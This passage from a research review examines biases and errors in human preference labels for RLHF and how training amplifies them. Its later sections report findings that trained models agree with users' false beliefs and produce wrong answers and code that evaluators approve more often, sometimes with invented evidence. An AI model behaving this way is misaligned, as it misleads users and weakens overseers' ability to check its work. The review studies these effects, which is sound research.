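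Position had a large effect on choices between the identical stockings, but it seems to have only a small effect on choices between chatbot answers. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, people favored neither position on average. *PARIKSHA* (2024) provides a stronger test because it repeated 10% of its comparisons of multilingual chatbot answers with the two options switched. People were consistent more than 90% of the time on average.

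This limits how much position could have mattered. If a rater picks an answer only because it comes first, switching the order will change their choice, so position decided fewer than 10% of these comparisons. Even if position always favoured the first answer, that answer would win at most 55% of the time when the two were otherwise evenly matched. The true effect is probably smaller, because some raters would have changed their minds even if the order had stayed the same.

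*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slight lean toward the second answer in a dataset used to train reward models. Raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and had no preference in the rest. The second answers may have been better, because the helpfulness scores that raters had given each answer separately also favoured the second, by 39.3% to 33.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger chatbots may have written more of the second answers. But seeing an answer second could also have raised both its score and its chance of being chosen.

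It is unclear why people were so much more consistent in *PARIKSHA* than in the three-day retest. They may have remembered their earlier labels, or one answer in a pair may more often have been clearly worse. The type of judgement could matter too. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people's judgements were very stable when they saw the same pairs of answers again in reverse order after a delay. But they seem to have been rating how similar the answers were, which may be easier than deciding which is better.

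### Tiredness, haste and strain

Good data on fatigue in pairwise labelling is scarce. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked quality during long sessions of side-by-side comparison. On its measure, quality fell by 0.08 an hour for people making simple A-or-B choices and by 0.03 an hour for people using the paper's proposed, more detailed form. Each group had only five people, so one or two who tired quickly could explain the difference.

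*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for "autopilot" behaviour in three people labelling the sentiment of texts. At first, they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average. By the last batches, this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement between them had fallen. Tiredness is a plausible cause, but a change in the mix of texts could also lengthen the runs. With three equally common labels in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If one label's share grows to 60% and the others fall to 25% and 15%, the average run rises to 1.8, even for an alert rater.

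Tired raters bias preference labels if they fall back on a visible cue such as length or formatting. If they instead click the left-hand answer without reading, and the site randomises the sides, they add random error. Researchers could use timestamps to check whether the longer answer wins more often late in a session than early on.

None of these studies set a deadline, so the closest evidence on time pressure comes from the two kidney experiments. In both, slower responses went with less stable choices. People probably take longer over difficult choices, so this doesn't mean that a deadline would make them more consistent. A proper test would randomly assign some raters to a short time limit, similar to the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent on each pair of clips.

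Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distress could bias labels too. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example after reading many messages about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. The paper sets out this hypothesis, a method for auditing chatbots and a plan for a pilot study, but contains no data from raters. Their evidence that labelling is stressful comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence from preference ranking.

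Their arithmetic uses invented numbers, but it does show why the idea is worth testing. Suppose raters make 20% of labels under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. In an otherwise even contest, that answer's overall chance of winning would rise by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels would not shrink a shift of this kind. By the earlier sample-size formula, a study would need about 2,200 independent comparisons to detect it reliably.

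The planned pilot would not settle whether raters' preferences change as they see more distressing material. It would look for the predicted comforting style in three successive versions of one language model, which was trained on preference ratings from GPT-4o rather than from people. Testing for a change in raters would require records of what each person read and when, and companies rarely publish these.

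## What do patterned errors do to the system trained on them?

Patterned errors can do more damage than random ones, depending on which pairs raters get wrong and whether their mistakes favour the same kind of output. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which a program makes the mistakes. In the main experiment with people, training made a model's wrong answers harder to spot, but flaws in the training set-up make it unclear why.

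### Simulated raters and robots

Li and colleagues trained three simulated robots, called Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped, on labels from a program that knew the true reward. The program deliberately flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. In the uniform condition, it picked the pairs to flip at random. In the others, it picked them by one of eight rules, including these:

- **Similarity errors** fall on the pairs whose clips are most alike.
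- **Uncertainty errors** fall on the pairs for which the reward model predicts the most nearly equal totals.
- **Hybrid errors** fall on pairs that score highly on a mixture of two rules.

For a hybrid of similarity and uncertainty, the mixture is

score(A, B) = α · similarity(A, B) + (1 − α) · uncertainty(A, B).

With α at 0.5, a pair that scores 0.9 for similarity and 0.5 for uncertainty gets a combined score of 0.7. The program flips the labels of the highest-scoring pairs until it reaches the chosen error rate, so N, the chance of a flip, is 1 for those pairs and 0 for all others.

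The robots learned through RIME, an algorithm that tries to filter out wrong labels by flagging those the reward model rates as unlikely. Suppose the model gives clip A a 95% chance of winning. A label for B then adds 3.0 to the loss, while a label for A adds only 0.05, so a wrong label is easy to detect. Uncertainty errors fall on pairs where the model gives each clip a 50% chance. Either label then adds 0.69, so the filter can't use the loss to identify the wrong one.

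The table shows how often a robot earned less under patterned errors than under uniform errors at the same rate. Each row has 24 comparisons, from eight rules and three robots.

| Labels flipped | Patterned errors did more harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| 20% | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| 30% | 18 of 24 | 75% |
| 40% | 16 of 24 | 67% |

The 83% is weaker evidence than it looks. Each comparison uses averages of five training runs, and the runs varied so much that none of the 24 differences at the 10% error rate is statistically significant on its own. The eight comparisons for each robot also use the same uniform result as their baseline, so if those uniform runs went unusually well by chance, all eight rules would look harmful. For one hybrid, Li and colleagues tried several values of α and chose one separately for each robot and error rate, which may exaggerate the hybrid's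 effect.

Other results suggest a real difference. On three tasks with a simulated robot arm, patterned errors did more harm than uniform errors in all 15 comparisons at the 10% rate. The largest gap was on HalfCheetah with 40% of labels flipped, where the average return was 309 under uniform errors, 2 under uncertainty errors and 0 under the hybrid of similarity and uncertainty.

The errors also hurt PEBBLE, an algorithm without a filter, which did worse under one of the hybrids than under uniform errors in 91% of cases. Li and colleagues report that algorithms without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four algorithms compared were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result suggests that the filter was a handicap.

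### When wrong labels do little harm

Li and colleagues describe similarity errors as easier to learn from. Two nearly identical clips earn nearly the same reward, so choosing the wrong one distorts the reward model only slightly. On Walker, training with similarity errors at the 40% rate produced a return of 360, compared with 120 for uniform errors.

But similarity errors did less harm than uniform ones in only 6 of 24 combinations of task and error rate across the three robots and the three robot-arm tasks. Li and colleagues also measured similarity with a neural network that compresses each clip into a short list of numbers, and found the resulting errors harder to learn from. On the three robots, however, both versions of similarity errors did less harm than uniform errors in 4 of 12 combinations.

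A more striking exception is CartPole, a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. A small vision-language model, a program that can compare images, provided the labels, and 45.8% of them were wrong. The cart trained on these labels scored −201, where closer to zero is better. With uniform errors at the same rate, it scored −2,237.

Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of images in which the pole stood at almost the same angle. Suppose that nine in ten pairs were like this and the model labeled them at random, getting half wrong. Its overall error rate would then reach 45.8% if it mislabeled only 8% of the clear pairs. If the errors were uniform, it would mislabel about 46% of the clear pairs too, and the labels would give the learner almost no useful information.

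Larger versions of the same model did not show this advantage. They mislabelled 7% and 0.8% of pairs, and the carts trained on their labels scored −158 and −46, compared with −22 and −23 for uniform errors at the same rates. Each of those results comes from one training run. In a harder task, pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm, no version of the model produced labels good enough to train the robot to succeed. The CartPole results show that a learner can do well despite a very high error rate when the errors fall on pairs that hardly matter, but they do not show that this usually happens.

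### Simulated errors in chatbot labels

Wu ran a similar test with chatbot answers, using HH-RLHF, the dataset from the choice-blindness experiment. Its labels came from people and already contained some human error. Wu then used a program to flip 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels at random. Wu trained a small reward model (86 million parameters) and a larger one (2 billion) on the results, and tested both on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

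Wu measured the strength of the reward signal by the margin, the average amount by which a reward model scores the answer people chose above the one they rejected. Flipping 16.3% of labels halved the small model's margin, and flipping 32.6% halved the larger model's. Yet the small model's accuracy in predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. Wu concludes that a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the damage.

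Label errors can shrink the gap between two responses' scores without harming the reward model. Suppose people choose A over B 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. If a program flips 16% of the labels at random, A wins only 70% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.87. The reward model still scores A higher, and a developer who needs larger gaps can multiply every score by a constant.

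Changes in the order matter more. With 10% of labels flipped, the small model disagreed with the model trained on unaltered labels on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, judged by the dataset's own labels. With 30% flipped, the models disagreed on 20% of pairs, and the changes were more often for the worse.

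Random errors also made the reward model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with unaltered labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were flipped, possibly because subtle signs of quality are harder to learn from unreliable labels, while length remains easy to detect. If so, random errors by raters can produce a systematic error in the trained system.

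Wu then used each reward model to select the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. That last result was guaranteed, because flipping half the labels at random makes them independent of what people originally chose.

The reward model trained on unaltered labels scored the selected answers, with no human judges, so it had an advantage when scoring its own selections. Wu also points out that every reward model, even the one trained on labels set by coin toss, gave higher scores as it chose from more answers. Any scoring rule would do this, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 16.

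### Close in score or alike in content?

Wu also flipped the labels on selected pairs instead of random ones. In one condition, Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the largest margins (the clear ones), and in another the 30% with the smallest (the close calls). Flipping the clear pairs changed the small model's preferred answer on 23% of test pairs, not much more than random flips at the same rate. Flipping the close calls changed it on 40%, almost as many as assigning every label at random.

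This seems to contradict the CartPole result, in which errors on close pairs did little harm. But two answers can have similar scores without being alike, as when one is accurate and curt and the other is friendly and vague. A wrong label on that pair trains the reward model to score friendliness above accuracy, which also affects its scores for other pairs. A wrong label on two images of a pole at almost the same angle has little effect, because the model can hardly give them different scores. The HalfCheetah results fit this explanation, since uncertainty errors did far more harm than similarity errors at the 40% rate.

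It is still odd that flipping the labels on clear pairs did so little harm. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label pushes two scores apart or together with a force of 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. A wrong label pushes with a force of 0.95 when the gap is 3, but only 0.5 when the scores are equal, so wrong labels on clear pairs should be especially disruptive. The dataset records only which answer won, so the margins probably came from a reward model, but Wu does not explain how they were calculated. The result needs repeating with a ranking of clarity that other researchers can check.

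Raters who can't decide would probably guess, so neither condition closely resembles what people do. If they guessed on the closest 30% of pairs, the reward model would learn nothing from those labels, rather than learning the opposite of the truth.

### How training enlarges a one-way error

The rules Li and colleagues used determine where errors fall, but none makes the rater consistently favour one kind of clip. A small error that always favours the same kind of output can grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens with a bias towards agreeing with users' false beliefs.

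Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and says they think it can. Some of the chatbot's possible replies agree and others correct the mistake. Ideal RLHF changes the probability of each reply y according to its score r(y):

P_after(y) = P_before(y) · e^(β · r(y)) / Z

β is the strength of the training, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If agreeing replies have higher scores, their share grows with β.

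The table applies this formula to a chatbot that agrees with the user 30% of the time before training. It assumes that all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies have another, and that the gap between the scores is calculated from raters' choices using the Bradley-Terry model.

| Raters choose the agreeing reply | Score gap | Agreement after training, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
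| 45% | −0.20 | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 39% | 76% | 96% |

A 55 to 45 tilt toward answers that agree with the user is too small for many user studies to detect, yet strong training could turn it into a chatbot that agrees with most false beliefs. Random errors don't have this effect. Flipping 10% of the labels at random would reduce the 55% to 54% and leave a 50-50 split unchanged.

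Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies has a similar effect without any further training. If the chatbot agrees with the user 30% of the time and agreeing replies always score higher than corrections, the highest-scoring of four replies will agree 76% of the time, because a correction is chosen only when all four replies are corrections.

### When does the amplification argument hold?

The chatbot has to produce both kinds of reply before training. If it agrees with a false belief only 1% of the time, a 55% tilt and a β of 5 raise that rate to less than 3%. So a chatbot that is confident of the facts is largely protected, unless the training is very strong.

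In reality, scores also vary among agreeing replies and among correcting ones. Agreement then rises if and only if the average of e^(β · r) is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. When training is gentle (small β), this amounts to comparing the average scores. When training is strong (large β), a few corrections with very high scores can outweigh many agreeing replies with moderately high ones, so agreement may fall even though agreeing replies score higher on average.

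To connect the scores to the labels, Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as

B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)],

where P is the chance that raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one, and the average covers all such mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, B equals the gap in average score. Gentle training then increases agreement when B is positive.

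B can be negative even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is −0.09 because the rare large losses outweigh the frequent small wins. Very gentle training would therefore slightly reduce agreement.

This exception is limited, at least when all corrections have the same score, as they do in the example. In that case, a majority preference for agreement always increases agreement once β reaches 1. In the example, setting β to 1 almost eliminates the bad replies and makes the popular ones more common, so a chatbot that agreed 30% of the time would agree 37% of the time.

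The Bradley-Terry model may also describe the raters badly, and then a positive B does not guarantee that agreement gets a higher average score. Shapira and colleagues prove that it does if B is larger than ε / [δ(1 − δ)], where ε is the average error in the model's predicted choice rates on mixed pairs, and all actual and predicted rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the rates lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 3 percentage points, B has to exceed 0.33 for this guarantee to hold, which corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing reply about 58% of the time.

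### Do existing reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions in which a user suggested an answer or challenged the chatbot's initial answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that supported the user and 64 that prioritized accuracy. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the reward models gave the supportive replies a higher average score.

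The reward models therefore favoured correction on most questions, so training on their scores would usually reduce agreement. When Shapira and colleagues used one of these models to select the best of several replies, agreement rose on questions where the model favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

The 30% to 40% figure does not measure bias in raters. The two sets of replies came from different instructions, so the reward models may also have responded to differences in tone or length. In some question templates the user suggests the correct answer, and one question asks for the chatbot's favourite colour. Rewarding agreement is not a mistake in either case.

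These tests used no new human labels, so they can't show whether people's choices produced the tilt. Raters could favour agreement because it sounds supportive or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the effect of shared beliefs should be strongest when the same person writes the question and labels the answers, but they have not tested this. Bharadwaj and colleagues found no overall preference for agreement among paid raters judging replies to other people's opinions. If their 50% result is right, B may be close to zero for such labels, and training would have little to amplify.

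### Do people miss more mistakes after training?

The main human evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In this study, people checked a language model's work from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions for each of two tasks.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited on the freelancing site Upwork then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups had completed a trial round, after which the researchers dismissed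 the weakest or most careless participants. Participants in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, with different rewards. The table shows how often people misjudged the model's work and how often they approved it when it was wrong (the false-positive rate).

| Task | Source of the reward | All errors, before and after | Wrong work approved, before and after |
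|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's ratings of single answers to such questions | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading | Pairwise votes on Chatbot Arena | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests of the program | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct, but people approved its work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the reading task, they approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. Taking a majority vote among more people would then make wrong answers more likely to be approved. If each person independently had a 65% chance of being misled by a wrong answer, a majority of five would approve it 76% of the time.

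The evaluators seemed to be trying just as hard. They used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds versus 540). The trained model's wrong programs were harder to follow and often passed all the test cases evaluators wrote. Its wrong answers in the reading task were more consistent and contained more convincing evidence, some of it invented. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer about scientific publishing because of the statistics in it.

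Part of the rise in false positives may reflect raters' confidence. People rated their belief that the work was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted only the top two ratings as approval. Someone who moved from "not sure" to 75% on a wrong answer therefore counted as switching from rejection to approval. That change is still harmful, but it is smaller than going from certain the answer was wrong to certain it was right. The programming result also rests on only ten people, nine of whom made more errors after the model's training (p = 0.049).

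These figures concern judgements of single outputs, not preference labels. The evaluators were practised readers or programmers with limited time, and the study had no comparison group of experts with unlimited time. It therefore cannot show whether non-experts are easier to mislead.

The reward for programming did not come from human labels, because there were too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, since people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements almost as well (0.59) as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63). The programming result therefore shows what can happen when training exploits an automated imitation of a habit that evaluators share.

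Wen and colleagues also trained control models with a reward only for correct work. These models became more accurate, and people's false-positive rates rose much less than with the original rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than training in general, made wrong work more convincing.

### Was the training set-up to blame?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these experiments and found that it had cut the passages in the reading task so short that the model could rarely have known the right answer. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether the argument was true.

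Rerunning the training with the original set-up raised the reward but slightly lowered accuracy. The trained models also gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions. If a model can't find the right answer, this training can teach it little except how to defend a guess.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but truncated the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement.

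Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often work with incomplete information. This is true of some labelling work, but the original paper does not give this explanation and presents the training as standard practice. A rater who has skimmed a passage also has more information than a reward model that was never given the passage.

The programming task had milder flaws. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect, but they did not rerun the training.

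The evaluators approved more wrong work from the model after it was trained, and the critique does not cast doubt on that. It does weaken the case that ordinary human labels cause the increase, because the only condition trained on people's pairwise choices is the one that improved accuracy once the passages were restored. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so the repaired model's remaining wrong answers may still be unusually convincing.

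## What reduces bias in preference labels?

Researchers can get raters to follow a rule more closely or to repeat their own choices more often, but they have rarely tested whether this makes labels less biased. Statistical methods can correct some systematic errors after labeling if developers know something about where the errors are. Most tests of these methods use simulated raters. Language-model judges avoid some human weaknesses but have biases of their own.

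### Teaching raters the algorithm's rule

In the delivery-van study, Knox and colleagues changed the algorithm's formula to fit the way people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people's choices fit the formula. They taught every participant the rewards in the same van game, then randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they steered towards either partial return (the total reward within a clip) or regret (how far the driving fell short of the best possible).

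They steered people in three ways:

- Showing the numbers: the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, but the researchers did not tell participants to use it.
- Training: participants learned to calculate the quantity and practised on 12 pairs with feedback.
- Rewording the question: the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

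In another experiment, people were trained on the van game and then labeled clips from a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. The table shows how often their labels matched the choice of someone who follows the rule perfectly.

| Method | People per group | Match with partial return (control / steered) | Match with regret (control / steered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | 48.6% / 75.3% | 55.9% / 75.8% |
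| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% / 75.5% | 68.8% / 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% / 86.3% | 72.9% / 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% / 65.2% | 69.9% / 68.7% |

Showing the numbers had a large effect, though the groups in that experiment labelled different pairs, which may explain part of the effect. Developers can't use this method because they would need to already know the reward function that the labels are supposed to reveal.

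Training is more practical, but the trained groups also answered a different question. They had to pick the path with the highest "score so far" (partial return) or the highest "biggest possible final score" (equivalent to the lowest regret). The experiment therefore doesn't show how well trained people would follow the rule if simply asked which path they preferred.

The smaller effects are uncertain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that training on regret and rewording the question for partial return had statistically significant effects, but their main tests treat every label as independent. By the earlier sample-size formula, 50 labels from each of ten people carry about as much information as 145 independent ones. By that standard, the four changes of about 20 points or more are clearly larger than chance would produce, but the 7-point and 10-point changes could be due to chance.

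Training in partial return carried over to the spaceship game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired. Its members found it harder to focus than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and thought they were worse at working out the quantity (4.6 against 6.0). Fatigue is plausible because calculating regret means finding the best route from the end of each clip on an unfamiliar map. The researchers also suggest that the control group already followed regret too closely for training to help much, but its labels matched regret only 73% of the time, which left room for improvement.

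Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the van game where tunnels moved the van to a random place, each group of ten people answered one of three questions. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge the outcome, including where the van ended up. Instead, it moved their labels significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision and excludes luck.

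These results all come from people who understood the game well. The researchers removed 33 of 60 participants from the rewording experiment and 19 of 49 from the first training experiment, mostly for failing comprehension or attention checks. In that training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may differ in ability despite random assignment.

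### Does steering correct labels or distort them?

Participants did not always agree with the rule they learned. After the first training experiment, the researchers asked how often they had agreed that the path with the better number was the better path, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group 4.2. The partial-return group's labels followed the rule 75% of the time, even though the group agreed with it only moderately.

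Such labels distort what raters prefer, but they may still suit the algorithm. In the earlier two-car example, a rater trained in partial return should choose the car speeding towards a brick wall, because it has not crashed yet. An algorithm that assumes partial return can interpret this label correctly and learn about the danger from other clips that include the crash. If the data contain few crashes, though, the rater's untrained judgement would have been more useful for learning about the danger.

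The trained agent's behavior is a better test. In the van game, labels from people trained in regret led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's labels did. Labels from people trained in partial return did worse than the control group's, even though they matched the assumed rule much better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problem of the added constant, which also hampered partial return in the original van study. Closer agreement with the algorithm's rule is therefore not enough if the rule is a poor one to learn from.

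The results for agents trained on the labels are also less certain than those for the labels themselves. In the spaceship game, agents trained on the regret group's labels behaved near-optimally more often than those trained on the control group's, although the regret group's labels matched the regret rule no better. The researchers compared the performance curves by eye and did not test the differences statistically, so they may be due to chance.

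Steering can correct a mismatch between the rater's rule and the algorithm's, but it can't give raters knowledge they lack. A chess beginner who learns to ask which move was the better decision will still miss a brilliant sacrifice. Hiring experts or telling raters what the agent can do may help in such cases. Steering is also little help for single chatbot answers, where partial return and regret predict the same choices.

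### Helping raters notice more

Raters can also make mistakes by missing details. For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. One had not noticed the can bump into the table. Another changed their mind about which faults mattered after seeing more videos, and several found the work boring.

The researchers then built a labelling program to address these problems. It has buttons that jump to key moments, such as collisions, and charts that show when a movement is unusual. It starts with varied pairs so that raters can settle on their criteria early. It also repeats some pairs, praising raters who give the same answer and suggesting a break to those who don't.

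Forty-two people, most of them unfamiliar with robotics, each labelled 105 pairs. Half used the new program and half used an ordinary screen with two videos. On ten repeated pairs, people using the new program gave the same label 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the other group. People using the new program also took 39% longer (1,877 seconds against 1,350). The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence or mental effort.

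Ignoring ties, we would expect this improvement if the rate of random error fell from 12% to 6%. But the ordinary screen would produce 39% more labels in the same time. The number of labels needed to measure a slight preference is roughly proportional to 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the random error rate. By that formula, each label from the new screen provides about 34% more information, so the two screens provide about the same information per hour.

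The study had no answer key, so it doesn't show whether the more consistent labels were more accurate. The new program could add a bias. If it highlights an unusually long path, raters may all give path length more weight than they otherwise would, which would make their labels more consistent. The program also changed several things at once, so we can't tell which helped.

### Are ratings better than pairwise choices?

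Rating one clip takes less time than comparing two. In White, Wu and colleagues' *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 20 people with no knowledge of the simulated robots spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between pairs, in random order. They gave 14.0 ratings a minute and 8.7 preferences a minute. Because each preference involves two clips, they got through more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (14.0).

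Robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on preferences, or better. But only seven people took part in each of the two tasks that the researchers could score, and results varied a lot between them. On one task, a participant's ratings produced a robot that ended with a reward below −10, while most others ended above 20. Ratings had a clearer advantage among the three best participants, but the researchers picked them after seeing how their robots performed, so we can't infer much about typical raters from that result.

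With both methods, robots trained on an expert's labels performed better than robots trained on non-experts' labels. This is one of the few direct comparisons of expert and non-expert labels for robot behaviour, but the expert was one of the researchers and supplied only one run per method on each task.

Participants found giving ratings less demanding than giving preferences, but liked the two methods equally. The study didn't check whether either kind of label was biased. Ratings can record that both clips are bad, which a preference can't. But people use rating scales differently, and their idea of a good clip may change as the robot improves.

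### Correcting labels after collection

The simplest remedy for random error is more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models on 300,000 simulated labels, 33.6% of which were wrong because of Bradley-Terry noise. Performance still followed the same mathematical trend as with perfect labels, though less tightly, and the theory predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy.

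*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the reference reward on 60% of pairs in one dataset of a robot hand handling a pen, and on 55% in another. The paper calls this noise, but raters who guessed would contradict the reward only about half the time. Unless the 60% is due to chance in a small sample, those raters probably judged by a different standard. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not help, and reversing the existing labels would help only if the reward is the right standard.

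Other methods try to identify the wrong labels. RIME, the filter that Li and colleagues tested, relies on the reward model already being right about most pairs. If most raters share a bias, the model learns it, and the filter may discard the minority's correct labels.

A method from Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, judges raters instead of single labels. It gives each rater a trust value α and assumes that

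P(A ≻ B) = σ(α · (r(A) − r(B))).

If clip A scores 1 higher than clip B, a rater with a trust value of α = 1 chooses A 73% of the time, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −1 chooses A 27% of the time. The algorithm learns the scores and the trust values together. It can then ignore a rater who guesses and reverse the labels of one who consistently picks the worse clip.

The method requires a record of who gave each label, and most raters have to be reliable. Reversing every score and every trust value at once fits the labels equally well, so the algorithm relies on the majority to choose between the two solutions. With a reliable majority, it chose correctly in about 99% of simulated settings. If most raters prefer confident answers and the confident answer is always the less accurate one, the method would treat a careful rater as someone giving deliberately wrong labels and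 reverse their labels. If confidence misleads the majority on only some pairs, those raters get positive trust values and their biased labels stay in.

Xu and colleagues let the error rate vary by pair. As before, let N be the chance that a label is flipped, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The loss is

loss = −log[(1 − N) · p + N · (1 − p)].

When p is 0.05, an ordinary loss pushes the scores towards the recorded label with a force of 0.95. If N is 0.1, the force falls to 0.27, because the label is probably a mistake. At N = 0.5 the label has no effect, and above that it pushes the scores in the opposite direction. Older methods use the same N for every pair, so they cannot identify the pairs that mislead people.

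The difficulty is estimating N. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time. All three of these explanations fit:

| True preference for A | Chance of a flip (N) | Observed choices of A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 60% |
| 80% | 1/3 | 60% |
| 20% | 2/3 | 60% |

We can't tell from the labels for this pair which explanation is right. Xu and colleagues' method estimates N from features of the pair, such as length, and from what the chatbot learns early in training, before it starts to fit mistakes. Their guarantee that the method works as well as training on clean labels holds only if these estimates are accurate. If the chatbot learns early on to prefer longer answers, because length is easy to detect, the method could mistake correct labels for flipped ones. Adjusting scores for style has a similar problem, since the developer must decide in advance which features voters should not value.

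### Using a program to detect biased choices

A method from May 2026 uses a language model to supply the missing information. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a number β to the Bradley-Terry formula and set it separately for each label:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(β · (r(A) − r(B))), where β = σ(k · (θ − D)).

D is the language model's estimate of the chance that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. θ sets how high D must be before the label loses influence, and k sets how suddenly that happens. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The method can ignore a biased label, but it never switches which answer is preferred.

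The study tested this with questions about known biases, each with a correct answer and a biased one. A typical question describes Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. It asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. Many people pick the second option, which cannot be more likely than the first.

A program, rather than people, labelled the pairs, marking the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of cases. The researchers then trained a chatbot on them. Before this training, the chatbot answered 42.4% of test questions correctly.

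| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, fixed β | Correct answers, adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

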